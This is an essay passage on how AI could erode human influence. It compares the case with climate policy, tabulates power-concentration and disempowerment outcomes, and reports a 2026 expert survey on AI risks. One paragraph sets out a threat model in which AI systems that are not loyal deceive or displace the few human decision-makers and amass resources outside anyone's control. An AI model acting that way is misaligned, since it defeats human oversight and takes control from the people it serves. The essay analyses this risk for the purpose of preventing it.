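Climate change is the obvious example of a danger that people saw coming and did not prevent. Governments received the first report of the UN's scientific panel in 1990 and signed a climate treaty in 1992, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990. Each country pays the full cost of its own cuts and gets only a small part of the benefit, and companies with a lot to lose lobbied against limits. Sahoo argues that visible crises take attention and money away from slow structural problems, and this describes climate policy fairly well.

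Even so, climate action has made some progress. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, compared with the 3 to 3.5°C projected when countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. Solar panels helped a lot. They became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s, and a country can now often save money while cutting emissions.

Climate policy is helped by the falling price of cleaner alternatives. Human oversight of AI is unlikely to get similar help, because AI, which people might want to limit, gets cheaper and better every year, while an hour of a human reviewer's time costs as much as before. Emissions are also easy to measure, but there is no agreed measure of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, how much money AI systems spend unsupervised, and the share of major corporate decisions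 they make, but no government publishes these figures.

In other respects AI is the easier case. Only a few companies and countries can build the most capable AI systems, whereas almost everyone causes some carbon emissions. The world dealt with the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer much faster than with carbon dioxide, partly because a few companies made most of them. But those companies had substitutes to sell, and switching cost their customers little. An AI company that gives up autonomy for its agents may have no comparable substitute to sell.

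Delay is probably more dangerous with AI than with climate change. Thirty years of inaction made climate change more expensive to address, but people could still vote and governments could still act. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a society that waits to address its loss of influence also loses the ability to do so.

### A few people in control, or nobody

The same loop could end with a few humans in charge or with none. Oil states are evidence for the first outcome. Oil money made many rulers less dependent on their people, but because oil has no preferences and gives no advice, the rulers still made the decisions.

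| Whose aims AI systems serve | Whose claims the state protects | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Their owners' or users' | Most people's | Humans broadly keep control |
| Their owners' or rulers' | A few people's | Power concentration |
| No human's in particular | Most people's, on paper | Relative disempowerment: people may live well but no longer steer |
| No human's in particular | Nobody's | Absolute disempowerment |

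For humans as a whole to lose out, the few at the top would have to lose control as well. They could lose it to misaligned AI systems, or by depending on better-informed agents, as a company's owner does. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing laws are. A president who relies on AI systems this way holds all the formal power but may decide very little. Rivalry between states would add pressure to defer to AI systems, because a ruler who insisted on understanding each military or economic decision might fall behind one who did not.

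Rulers would lose more than anyone if humans lost control to AI systems, and Davidson and Greenblatt argue that rulers could have AI advisers to warn them. If AI systems are reliably loyal, power is therefore more likely to concentrate in a few people than to pass to AI systems. If they aren't, power could concentrate first and do little to prevent humans from losing control later, because the remaining decision-makers would be few enough for AI systems to deceive or displace. AI systems with enforceable property rights could also accumulate resources that no ruler controlled.

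### What 272 experts expected

The largest relevant collection of expert opinion is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by September 2030. The top level, catastrophic, included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy on a civilisational scale.

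The experts estimated the risks in two scenarios. In the first, governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In the second, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The experts gave the centralisation of power an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm in the first scenario (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%) and an 11% chance in the second. The estimate for competition between developers and between states fell further, from about 17% to 7%. One participant called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often also best placed to profit from it.

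Each expert also chose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and power centralisation came second, at 23.5%. Overreliance on AI, perhaps the reported category closest to handing over too many decisions, ranked eighth as a concern but only 20th by expected severity. The experts considered AI users extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. They held AI developers and governments primarily responsible for preventing most of the risks.

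These estimates are beliefs that nobody has checked against outcomes. The participants know about AI risks but have no particular record as forecasters, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. Participants rated only the risks they felt qualified to judge, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each risk. About 79% of participants came from Europe or North America. The second scenario did not specify which measures governments would take, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

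The study's category of power centralisation also mixes control with inequality, since its definition includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. A financial loss of just over $100 billion would count as catastrophic, though the world could recover from that within a few years. The experts looked only five years ahead, so gradual disempowerment could be well under way in 2030 and still count as little or no harm on their scale.
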